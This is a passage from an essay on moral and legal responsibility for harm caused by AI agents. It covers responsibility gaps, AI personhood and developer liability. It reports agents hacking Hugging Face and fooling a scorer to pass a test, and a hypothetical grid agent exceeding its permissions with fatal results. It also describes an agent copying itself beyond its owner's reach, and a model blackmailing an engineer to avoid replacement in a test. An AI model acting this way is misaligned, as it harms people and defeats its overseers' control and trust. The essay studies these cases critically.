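Suppose all of these doubts are mistaken, and the agent in the grid case understood what it was doing, could have stopped and chose not to. The developer would still have released it after watching it exceed its permissions, and the power company would still have removed the person who approved its actions. The agent's fault would not reduce theirs, because fault is not a fixed amount to be divided among those responsible.

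Johnson made a similar point twenty years before the Hugging Face attack, with an example close to it. She imagined a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns which methods work best. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson argues that they are still connected to the result, and that their ignorance means they took a risk by setting off something whose consequences they couldn't foresee. She treats the designer, the program and the user as acting together, and thinks we should examine all three.

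*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reaches a similar view by comparing the user of an AI agent to someone who delegates work to a human agent. Users remain responsible for what they could foresee, and can't pass all of that responsibility to the model's supplier or the tool's maker. The comparison assumes that neither the model nor the tool contains hidden malicious instructions. If either did, the user would have a much better excuse.

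If an AI system had free will, its developers might be less to blame for the harm it did, because we sometimes excuse a person when someone else freely chose to do the harm. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not usually to blame when the buyer stabs somebody. But that excuse depends on the shopkeeper having had no reason to expect the stabbing. An employer who catches a guard stealing and then gives him the keys to the vault is not excused by the guard's free will, and a developer that had seen its agent break the rules would be in a similar position.

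### Could the law make it a person?

Whether an AI system can be a legal person is a separate question, because a legal person need not have a mind. Alexander, Simon and Pinard explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. AI systems are objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, the law attributes the harm to a subject, such as a manufacturer or an animal's owner, or treats the event as an act of God.

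Alexander and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of legal person. Human beings are natural persons, whose rights rest on facts about their nature, and the law merely recognises them. Companies are fictional persons, which the law creates for convenience and can abolish. Someone can propose making AI a fictional person without claiming that it thinks or feels.

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, with responsibility for making good the damage they caused. The next year, experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter that the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and that no existing model of personhood suited robots. Parliament changed course in 2020, when it declared that AI systems did not need legal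 personality.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) have since revived the idea in a more flexible form in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns to solve practical problems, and they think a society can assign its parts separately. An AI system might be subject to penalties without having a vote, or be culpable without anyone deciding that it is conscious. It needs an "address", a stable identity through which others can find it and make it face consequences.

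This claim is about what would be useful, so objections about consciousness mostly do not apply to it. But if culpability is a status we confer because it is convenient, conferring it on a machine does not show whether the machine deserved blame.

In practice, companies might use AI persons to shield themselves from liability. If the developer in the grid case had set up its agent as a separate legal person with \$1 million, and only the agent were liable, the families of the 4,000 dead would get \$250 for each death. The developer would keep whatever it had earned from selling the agent. Business owners already limit their losses by putting risky operations into companies with few assets, though courts can sometimes hold the owners liable anyway. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the AI person to have enough money or insurance, or by keeping the developer and deployer liable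 alongside it. But if the developer stays liable, victims gain little from being able to sue the AI as well.

Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and various natural or inanimate things. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would combine a ban with rules that place responsibility for an AI system's harm on the people behind it. A ban stops people and companies from avoiding liability by assigning it to the AI as a legal person, but it doesn't by itself determine which of them must pay.

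### Duties without rights

A narrower proposal is to give AI agents only legal duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* starts from the idea that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law for the people they work for. But the law doesn't currently impose duties on AI systems, so telling one to obey the law has little meaning. The institute would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights.

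A simpler alternative, which the institute calls the fictive approach, is to say that an AI agent broke the law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. Legislators would not have to invent a new kind of legal entity, and most people probably already mean this when they say that an AI system committed a crime.

The institute's main objection is that the comparison may stop making sense as agents become less like people. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies, erase its memory and talk to hundreds of people at once, and it is unclear what the law would say about a human who did that. The Hugging Face attack already raises the problem, since no single human could have been 700 of the attackers. Another objection is that the fictive approach can't handle a law written only for AI, because no human could break it.

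Actual legal duties would make it easier to say what an agent did wrong, but they wouldn't necessarily change what it does. OpenAI had a written specification that forbade conduct like the July attack, as Weil notes, and had trained its models to follow it. The agents also had explicit instructions for the test. None of this restrained them, and a statute probably wouldn't have either, unless it led OpenAI to train or supervise them differently. An agent's legal duties would therefore have to take effect mostly through the company.

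### The bouncer

Employer liability is the most direct way for that to happen. An employer has to pay for torts (civil wrongs for which a court can award damages) that an employee commits at work, even if it hired and trained the employee carefully. Weil writes that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to do well in an internal exercise.

The rule makes an employer liable only if the employee has committed a wrong. An AI agent currently can't commit one, because it has no duties in tort to breach. If the law gave it such duties, a company would owe damages when a victim showed that the agent had breached one while doing the company's work and that the breach caused the harm, however careful the company's own staff had been. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage of actual duties, though it accepts that lawmakers could achieve the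 same result by extending the fictive approach to employers.

The approach may fail because it requires the agent to have been doing the company's work. Weil compares two nightclub bouncers. The club has to pay when one works the door too roughly and breaks a customer's arm, but not when the other abandons his post to assault a romantic rival, because the second bouncer is pursuing his own aim.

Weil treats the Hugging Face agents like the rough bouncer, because they used unlawful means to pursue the high score that OpenAI had told them to get. He wrote this in July, before the investigators' findings about why the agents acted as they did. The findings probably don't change his conclusion, because fooling the scorer was still a way to pass OpenAI's test.

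But suppose training had given the agents a goal that OpenAI never intended, and they had broken into Hugging Face to pursue it. They would resemble the bouncer who went after his rival, and Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable. This result is awkward because agents with their own goals are among the ones people fear most, yet under this rule a developer would be less liable for them than for agents that pursued their assigned task too roughly.

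The line would also be hard to draw in practice. The victims' lawyer would call the research model's habit of cheating a means to the assigned end, while the company's lawyer might call it the model's own agenda. A court can usually find out about a human bouncer's rival, but with an AI agent it would have to interpret records that the company holds, and these may not show what the agent was trying to achieve.

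Even when the rule works, it may make only one of the companies involved liable. In the grid case, the power company gave the agent its task, so it looks more like the employer. The developer, which knew about the three bad runs, might be no more liable under this rule than an agency that trained the bouncer. The families could still sue the developer for its own carelessness, but they would have to prove that it was careless.

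### Agents with no owner

None of this helps if nobody can find an employer. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Even while its makers are alive, they may be hard to identify if the system uses open-source code from contributors all over the world.

In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) gives the similar example of an agent called Lucy, which opens a digital wallet only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez runs the AI Rights Institute and so has a stake in the debate, but says no one has yet documented an agent like this. Lopez notes that the agents in the Hugging Face case belonged to OpenAI, so California knew whom to sue.

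Leibo and colleagues propose a solution based on maritime law. A ship can do immense damage while its owner is far away or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. They suggest that a court might similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its core software.

The precedent of bringing cases against objects supports seizing things better than it supports making them legal persons. Alexander and colleagues point out that American courts have heard cases against 422 casks of wine and a consignment of Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness, and that no one thought the wine had legal duties. These cases let a court deal with property whose owner is absent or unknown. If that is all we need, legislators could let courts seize an ownerless AI agent's funds without giving the agent any new legal status.

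Ships are also easier to arrest than AI systems, because there is only one of each ship and it has to come into port. An agent like Lucy could have copies on servers in several countries, and seizing one would leave the others running. If the agent had no money, its victims would get nothing from it, even if the law treated it as a person.

The more urgent task is to trace agents to the people who launched them. Lopez describes one attempt, the Agent Name Service, which the Linux Foundation launched as a project on 10 November 2026. It is meant to work roughly like the internet's naming system for websites, so that others can check who is behind an AI agent. This should help with agents whose owners register them, but an escaped agent is unlikely to have an up-to-date entry. After the July attack, Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still couldn't tell which model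 had been responsible.

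## If the AI is not to blame, can it be that nobody is?

Some philosophers think that AI creates responsibility gaps in the strict sense, where blame seems due but nobody deserves it. If they are right, and the agent in the grid case cannot be at fault, the 4,000 deaths might be nobody's fault.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. An operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but he can blame the manufacturer if the candle explodes.

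Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit this arrangement:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict it.
2. A machine that learns changes the rules it follows, so its makers and operators cannot fully predict or control what it does.
3. They are therefore not to blame for harm that results from what it has learned.
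4. The machine is not to blame either.
5. So nobody is to blame.

One of his examples is AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines an advanced version that can adjust how it walks. It learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Sony didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy.

Matthias also gives technical reasons for the loss of control. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. But a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can read like a list of rules, so its makers have to infer from tests what it will do. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use is bound to make some errors. An agent may also act where its maker can't see it, and the maker may hear of a fault only much later.

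His best examples are machines that keep learning after purchase. A developer that finishes training a model before releasing it can at least test the version its customers will use. That version will still encounter situations nobody tested, so a weaker form of the second premise still holds.

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by ruling out the candidates in turn. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers built it to choose its own targets, so they didn't choose these soldiers. The officer who ordered its use couldn't control which targets it chose. The only remaining candidate is the machine, and it can't be punished.

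Matthias thinks we can't realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap. But Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Sparrow's argument is a poor defence for anyone who uses such a weapon, because he concludes that sending it into battle is wrong. If he is right, an officer who sends it anyway has done something wrong, and people have died as a result. Schieman, who describes arguments like Sparrow's as a staple of the literature on autonomous weapons, grants that people who release lethal robots are in an obvious sense responsible for what the robots then do.

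### Releasing an unpredictable machine is a choice

The first premise of Matthias's argument is that blame requires enough control, but the second shows only that control over a learning machine is incomplete, and incomplete control may still be enough. A farmer can't fully control a bull, but he is still to blame if he leaves the gate open and the bull tramples someone.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that a person can be responsible for events without having any control over them once they are under way. A driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car when it hit her, but the chapter argues that he is still responsible because he knew the risk and freely decided to drive. Similarly, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible if the child kills civilians, even though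 the child is a separate person whom the officer can't fully control.

The driver and the officer each made a decision while they still had control, and so did the developer and the power company in the grid case. Nobody forced the developer to release the agent or the company to switch off human approval.

A defender of the gap can reply that this makes too many people responsible. Every driver knows they might hit a cyclist, but we don't blame every driver who hits one. According to the chapter, the owner of a self-driving car is a candidate for punishment if the car hits someone, because the owner knew that such accidents happen. That seems harsh if the car was safer than a human driver and the owner had looked after it. Knowingly taking a risk makes someone blameworthy only if the risk was unjustified, so the developer is to blame only if releasing the agent was an unjustified risk.

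The defender could also say that the developer is to blame for releasing the agent but not for the deaths. Matthias similarly says that a maker might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but that this is "a different point" from being responsible for what a particular lift does. But we don't usually separate the two. If a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, we blame him for the death as well as the drinking, although he may have had no control by the time he reached the crossing. Some philosophers object that an equally drunk driver may get home safely by luck. That objection applies to blame in general, so it gives AI developers no special excuse.

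Loss of control alone therefore doesn't create a gap. The chapter concedes that one may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating them makes sense here, because the reply about the epileptic driver addresses lack of control but depends on his knowing the risk.

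### Does three in 1,000 count as unforeseeable?

The developer in the grid case couldn't predict whether the agent would exceed its permissions on any particular run, but it could predict that about three runs in 1,000 would go wrong. Matthias thinks this kind of knowledge doesn't help settle who is responsible, because it doesn't guarantee against errors. He gives the example of knowing that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best performance.

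Somebody still seems to be to blame, because a harm can be foreseeable even when nobody can predict each instance of it. If a drug kills three patients in every 1,000, its maker can't say which patients will die, but nobody would call the deaths unforeseeable. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, takes the responsibility gap seriously but says the ordinary standard is whether an outcome was reasonably predictable, "even if improbable". By that standard, the developer could foresee that the agent would exceed its permissions again.

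The developer has a better excuse if it could foresee breaches but not deaths. Suppose that only one breach in 10,000 would kill anyone. The chance of a deadly breach in any one run would then be three in 10 million. But if customers ran the agent a million times, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one deadly breach would be about 26 per cent. A developer that plans to sell an agent widely has to consider all of those runs, because its decision to release the agent covers them all.

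Three breaches are also too few to give a precise rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval ranges from about one breach in 1,600 runs to about one in 115. The developer can't use this uncertainty as an excuse, because it could have run more tests. Even with no breaches in 1,000 runs, it could only have been 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about three in 1,000. A short test with no breaches is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely control something on which thousands of lives depend.

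What the developer should have foreseen also depends on where it expected customers to use the agent. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that users can often foresee the kinds of accident a machine may cause, even if they can't foresee a particular one. If the developer marketed the agent to power companies, it should have considered a power cut among the first dangers. If it sold the agent for office work and forbade customers to use it on a grid, it has a much better excuse.

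Three runs in 1,000 therefore doesn't make the behaviour unforeseeable, and the grid case is a poor example of a responsibility gap. The developer might still argue that the risk was worth taking or that it relied on the power company to supervise the agent. Those arguments would be about whether the developer acted reasonably, given that it knew about the three runs.

### Owing an answer without being to blame

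Even if nobody is to blame for a harm, someone may owe the victims an explanation. Kiener claims in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. He thinks a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

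Kiener defends this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver said this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, we would be appalled. Kiener thinks the best explanation for our reaction is that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. The duty to protect the child doesn't disappear just because the driver tried to meet it. He now has to do the next best thing, which includes facing the parents.

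With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. Kiener imagines a self-driving car with software written by Carol. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, designers, safety consultants and regulators who contributed to it and had a duty to guard against such accidents.

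In the grid case, the developer and the power company would both have to answer to the families, and neither could refer them to the other. The account is less clear about the engineer, who failed to stop the agent, because Kiener ties answerability to causing harm and sets aside the difficulties this creates for failures to act.

Kiener admits that his view has a problem. If hundreds of people are answerable, the families can't question them all, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. To address this, he draws on his earlier proposal that people in a suitable position could make themselves responsible for harm done by AI by declaring that they were. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He now replies that these people were already answerable. By stepping forward, they give the victims permission to hold them to account, so it is no longer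 unfair to single them out.

This could work if the right person volunteers, but nothing guarantees that anyone will. Governments or companies could make accepting this role a condition of certain jobs, so that the families would know in advance whom to ask. Even then, an innocent executive wouldn't become blameworthy by declaring that they were.

People who believe in a responsibility gap will object that Kiener has shown only that many people owe an explanation, not that anyone is to blame. He replies that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need blame, though he accepts that blame may be right if their answers reveal a fault. I doubt that this reply would satisfy the families of 4,000 people.

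They would want to know whether anyone had done wrong, and "we did our best" would be acceptable only if it were true.

### Moral entanglement

Goetze also accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that nobody may be to blame, and asks what the makers of a system then owe its victims. Goetze compares the makers to a parent whose child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parent didn't pour it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. A parent who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would have misunderstood something about being a parent.

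Goetze calls this relation "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The makers of an AI system choose its training data, what it is rewarded for and when to stop training it, so its behaviour reflects some of their intentions. They therefore have reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologise, offer compensation, explain what happened and change the system. They may even have to stop making it.

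This view has the advantage of relying on something people already do. Goetze criticises other solutions, including strict liability and professional codes, for imposing new rules without explaining why computing professionals in particular should bear the burden. But Goetze also thinks entanglement is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity, which awkwardly suggests that a devoted engineer owes the victims more than a colleague who works only for the money. It would be better to base the duty on what each of them contributed.

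A guilty company could also present itself as a blameless parent, because moral entanglement gives blameless people a reason to respond but doesn't determine who is blameless. In the grid case, the developer could apologise, pay for the funerals and promise improvements without discussing why it released the agent after the three runs.

### Closing one gap can leave others open

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that writers on the subject have run several problems together. They distinguish four, which could all appear in the grid case:

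| Gap | What is missing | Possible example in the grid case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | The engineer cannot tell the families why the agent cut the power |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | Ministers relied on outside experts and cannot justify dropping the testing rule |
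| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to do it | Staff who see the three bad runs think that safety is someone else's job |

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with culpability. Solving that problem may not help with the others. If a court found the developer's chief executive guilty, the engineer still couldn't explain what the agent had done. Better tools for explaining its decisions might help the engineer, but they wouldn't make staff care about the bad runs they saw. If a law made the developer pay for all harm, the families would receive compensation without learning whether anyone had done wrong.

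Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines created the culpability gap. Bureaucracies and companies can already cause harm for which no individual seems culpable, and AI adds to the problem because the technology is hard to understand. They propose designing whole systems, including the people and institutions around the machine, to respond to human reasons and suit human abilities. This is sensible advice for preventing disasters, but it doesn't determine who is to blame after one happens.

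### Would a gap be bad?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs argues that responsibility gaps, or cases in which nobody is to blame, need not be a problem even if they exist. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies that this makes no sense, because a gap is the absence of something that ought to be there, and compares a gap that troubles nobody to a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. Champagne may be right about the word, but Königs could drop it and still ask what we lose when nobody is to blame.

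*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* considers two things we might lose if nobody is to blame. The first is prevention, since we blame people partly so that they and others will behave better. According to the chapter, though, a programmer can sometimes prevent a repeat by correcting the system, without anyone being punished. The second is respect for the victims. Punishing a wrongdoer affirms that the victim mattered, but a funeral can also affirm this.

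The reply about prevention is too optimistic. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to be careful. Correcting the system also requires someone who wants to do it and does it well. OpenAI's repairs in July 2026, for example, kept its agents off the internet for only a few days. The reply about respect is better, provided that nobody was at fault. If someone was, a dignified funeral doesn't make up for failing to hold them responsible.

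In 2016, John Danaher described another problem, which he called the retribution gap. When people suffer serious harm, they often want to see someone punished for it. If a machine did the harm and no person deserves punishment, there is nobody they can rightly punish. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite him on the danger that people will then look for a scapegoat. In the grid case, the likely scapegoat is the engineer.

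A retribution gap can exist whether or not the wish to punish is reasonable. Someone who thinks retribution is barbaric should still worry about what angry people will do if they can't have it. Punishing a scapegoat can't be the remedy, since that is the injustice Danaher feared. A public inquiry might help by establishing what each person did, even if some of the victims' families remained angry.

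### Where a gap could remain

Sometimes nobody is to blame for a harm because the risk was worth taking. If an agent prevented many more deaths than it was likely to cause, and a fully informed public had accepted the remaining danger, a fatal accident might be nobody's fault. Victims could still have a claim to compensation, but blame would probably not be due, so this would not be a responsibility gap in the strict sense.

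A better candidate is a version of the grid case in which everyone behaves well. The developer tests the agent far more than 1,000 times on a realistic copy of the grid and sees no breach. The power company has a person approve each action. That person approves a series of steps, each within the agent's permissions and harmless on its own. Together, the steps cause a kind of failure that no engineer knew was possible, and 4,000 people die before anyone can stop it.

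Nobody in this version took an unjustified risk or overlooked something they ought to have known. If the agent can't be at fault either, nobody is to blame. This is a responsibility gap if blame still seems due, and otherwise only a terrible accident. Matthias himself says that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, society blames nobody and shares the cost. People may find it harder to accept that nobody is to blame for what the agent did, because it was pursuing a goal and its steps look like somebody's decisions.

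The excuse would work only once for each kind of failure, since developers and power companies would then know to look for it. A developer also couldn't excuse itself just by saying that it didn't understand its own agent. If it knew this when it released the agent onto a power grid, it knowingly took a risk. To be excused, it would need to have had good reason to believe that it understood the agent well enough, and after the break-ins of 2026 few developers could claim to be surprised that an agent had exceeded its permissions.

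## What can developers be blamed for?

Until they release an AI system, developers have more control over it than anyone else. They choose what to train it to do, run the tests, read the results and decide whether to release it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces this control to the way machine learning works. Before a system can learn, someone has to specify its objective, the score that training will push it to improve. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker chooses the sides and their weights, but not how any one roll comes out. How much developers are to blame therefore depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the worst outputs their system could produce.

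Hilbert adds that the chain of human intention is unbroken in current systems, because human decisions lie behind every output. But human decisions also lie behind every car crash, including those that are nobody's fault, so their presence alone doesn't establish blame. The comparison with the die is more useful because it focuses on what the maker knew.

Developers usually know the most as well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders can see little of how AI companies test their models or manage risks. In the grid case, the developer is the only party certain to have known about the three bad runs. The paper also points out that the danger begins during development, since a model could escape or be stolen before it goes on sale. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the fact that a model was unreleased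 is a weak defence for its developer.

### Risks that nobody agreed to take

The 4,000 people who died in the grid case had not accepted the risk. The power company agreed to the developer's terms, but it couldn't consent for everyone who used its electricity.

Lack of consent can't be enough for blame, because people impose small risks on one another all the time. Every driver endangers pedestrians without asking them. We accept this partly because one careful trip is very unlikely to hurt anybody and most pedestrians also benefit from cars. Drivers also have to follow rules that voters had some say in. A developer could defend a useful and well-tested medical system in the same way.

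This defence gets weaker as the possible harm grows. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that a nuclear engineer should worry about the same chance of killing a million people. If there were many reactors, each with many parts that could fail, and engineers ignored every risk that small, there would soon be a disaster.

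The elected government that dropped the testing rule didn't know that the agent in the grid case had already exceeded its permissions, so it can't have accepted that risk on the public's behalf, as the developer might claim. Developers can't easily claim that the public has silently agreed, either. In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), though they weren't voting against any particular model.

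### What a developer's warnings prove

Heads of AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe. Elon Musk of xAI told Fox News in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". In 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. AP quotes both, along with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the companies' conduct to Russian roulette. The comparison is arguably too kind, because the companies are putting other people at risk, not just themselves.

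After such statements, a company can't easily claim that it never considered a catastrophe, so it looks more like the reckless captain than the negligent one. But recklessness also requires that the risk was unjustified, which the warnings don't show. They are also very general. Someone can believe that AI has a one-in-four chance of going badly without expecting a particular agent to cut the power to a region.

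Test results are better evidence of foresight because they concern a particular model. Developers publish some of them in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model learned from fictional emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 per cent of runs, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options, so the figure doesn't predict how the model would behave in a real office. But having published the result, Anthropic would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen one of its models acting against the people in charge of it.

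A warning usually shifts some responsibility to the people who hear it, because they can then avoid the danger, as with the label on a bottle of bleach. But someone who hears on the news that AI might destroy civilisation can do very little about it. A developer that gives this warning has shown that it knew of the danger, but hasn't protected anyone. MeriTalk reported that at a hearing in September 2026, Senator Hawley rejected "all of this talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

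A sincere warning can also make the decision to go ahead worse. A company that puts the risk of disaster at one in four needs a far stronger reason to proceed than one that reasonably puts it at one in a million.

If warnings add to blame, though, companies may stop giving them. We can avoid this by judging a company on the evidence it had, whether or not it disclosed that evidence. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), an unfinished draft, argues that when we assign blame we should ask what a person had reason to believe, and that unreasonable beliefs can't justify an act. On that standard, a developer that kept quiet about bad test results is no less to blame than one that published them. An executive who warns the public in order to get binding rules deserves some credit for trying to reduce the risk, but less if the company could have taken the same precautions without a law.

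### "Someone else would have built it"

Some people who think AI is dangerous build it anyway, arguing that a less careful company would build it if they didn't. Hilbert quotes a version of this fear, in which one developer pauses to improve safety while others go ahead "without strong mitigations".

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title of his 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country didn't do this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same. Yet he finds the excuse hard to dismiss, because he judges acts by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that, on his view, an act that truly makes no difference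 isn't wrong.

Glover thinks we can't answer this argument by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned this way, because we have to describe the act fully. If every scientist took the job *whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*, the weapons would get made either way. So we have to look at the actual consequences.

An invented example shows the argument at its strongest. Suppose that a firm can build a powerful AI system with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If it abstains, a less careful rival will build one with probability $q$, at a risk of 1.2 per cent. The total risk if the firm abstains is then $0.012q$, so abstaining lowers the risk only if

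$$0.012q < 0.01, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{0.01}{0.012} \approx 0.83.$$

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival will build, abstaining cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If the chance is 95 per cent, abstaining raises the risk to 1.14 per cent. So a firm that is almost certain to be replaced can argue that building makes the world slightly safer.

The arithmetic is correct, but a real firm would struggle to show that it applies. The argument depends on the difference between 1 per cent and 1.2 per cent, and nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. Every firm also has a motive to see itself as more careful than its rivals. If two firms each estimate their own risk at 1 per cent and the other's at 1.2 per cent, at least one of them is wrong, but both may build.

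The example also works only if the rival does not build when the firm does. Suppose the rival still builds with probability $r$, and the two risks are independent. The total risk is then about 1 per cent plus 1.2 per cent times $r$. Even if the rival were certain to build in the firm's absence, the firm's entry would lower the total risk only if it cut the rival's chance of building below about 17 per cent. Several AI companies already sell similar models, so there is little reason to think that one company's entry stops the others from building.

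A firm's entry may even bring rivals in. Suppose that $q$ is 50 per cent before anyone starts, so the risk would be 0.6 per cent if the firm stayed out. The firm enters, its success persuades investors to back the rival, and $q$ rises to 95 per cent. Giving up would now leave a risk of 1.14 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the firm continues. It may now be right to continue, but only because the firm's own entry raised the risk of giving up. Parfit describes a similar case, in which two men shoot a third at the same moment, each knowing that the other will fire. Neither can save the victim by holding back at that point. But if they had agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because refusing at that earlier stage would have made a difference.

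Refusing can also lower $q$. Glover thinks that a scientist who turns down the weapons job on principle may make such work slightly less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. He also describes "spirals", in which each person's choice makes others more likely to do the same, as when people lose confidence in a currency because others are selling it. A leading AI company that stopped might start such a spiral, or it might only lose its customers. Glover accepts that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have too little influence for these effects to matter, but the heads of large AI companies have more influence and better prospects.

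Suppose the calculation is sound and the firm is right to build. If the catastrophe happens, the firm has still caused it. In a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free the rest if a visitor shoots one. Glover thinks the visitor should accept. Even so, the visitor will have killed someone, and he couldn't tell the dead man's family that it had nothing to do with him because a soldier would have done it anyway. He would owe them his reasons. The firm would likewise owe its victims its reasons, including the figures it relied on and how it got them.

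*The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* offers a reason why being replaceable doesn't remove responsibility. It argues that when several acts are together more than enough to cause a harm, one of them can still be wrong because of its causal relation to the harm, even if the harm would have happened without it.

The argument also justifies only the decision to build, not carelessness in building. The firm in the example poses a risk 0.2 percentage points lower than its rival's. If it cuts back on testing to stay ahead and its risk rises to 1.2 per cent, it no longer makes anyone safer. In the grid case, the developer might say that a competitor would have sold the power company a similar agent, but that doesn't explain why it ran no further tests after the three bad runs. If it says that the delay would have lost it the contract, it has to show that the competitor's agent was more dangerous,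 which is difficult when it hasn't found out how dangerous its own agent is.

### "Too many people were involved"

A large developer may have thousands of employees and many investors, so it can be hard to tell who is to blame for a failure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 paper on public officials. He argued that we should judge each official by what they contributed and what excuses they had, rather than blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands among four barriers to holding people accountable for computer failures. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after a series of failures by different people. Another barrier was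 the habit of blaming the computer.

Responsibility for a catastrophe should not be divided among the people who contributed to it. If it were, and 1,000 people worked on the agent in the grid case, each would answer for only four of the 4,000 deaths. Parfit illustrates the mistake with a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift, and all four are needed. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If the hundred lives are divided among the four, his share is only 25, so he should leave, but then the miners die. He can save all hundred by staying, and so can each of the others. Likewise, if four executives must all approve a release, each could have prevented all 4,000 deaths by refusing, and none can claim to be responsible for only 1,000.

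Blame is harder to assign when nobody could have stopped the release alone. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to approve it, and all five vote in favour. No single vote changed the result. In 1984 Parfit argued that an act in a case like this can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In a 1988 draft he concluded that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He also says there that only individuals can deserve blame, which conflicts with List's view that some organised groups can be responsible too.

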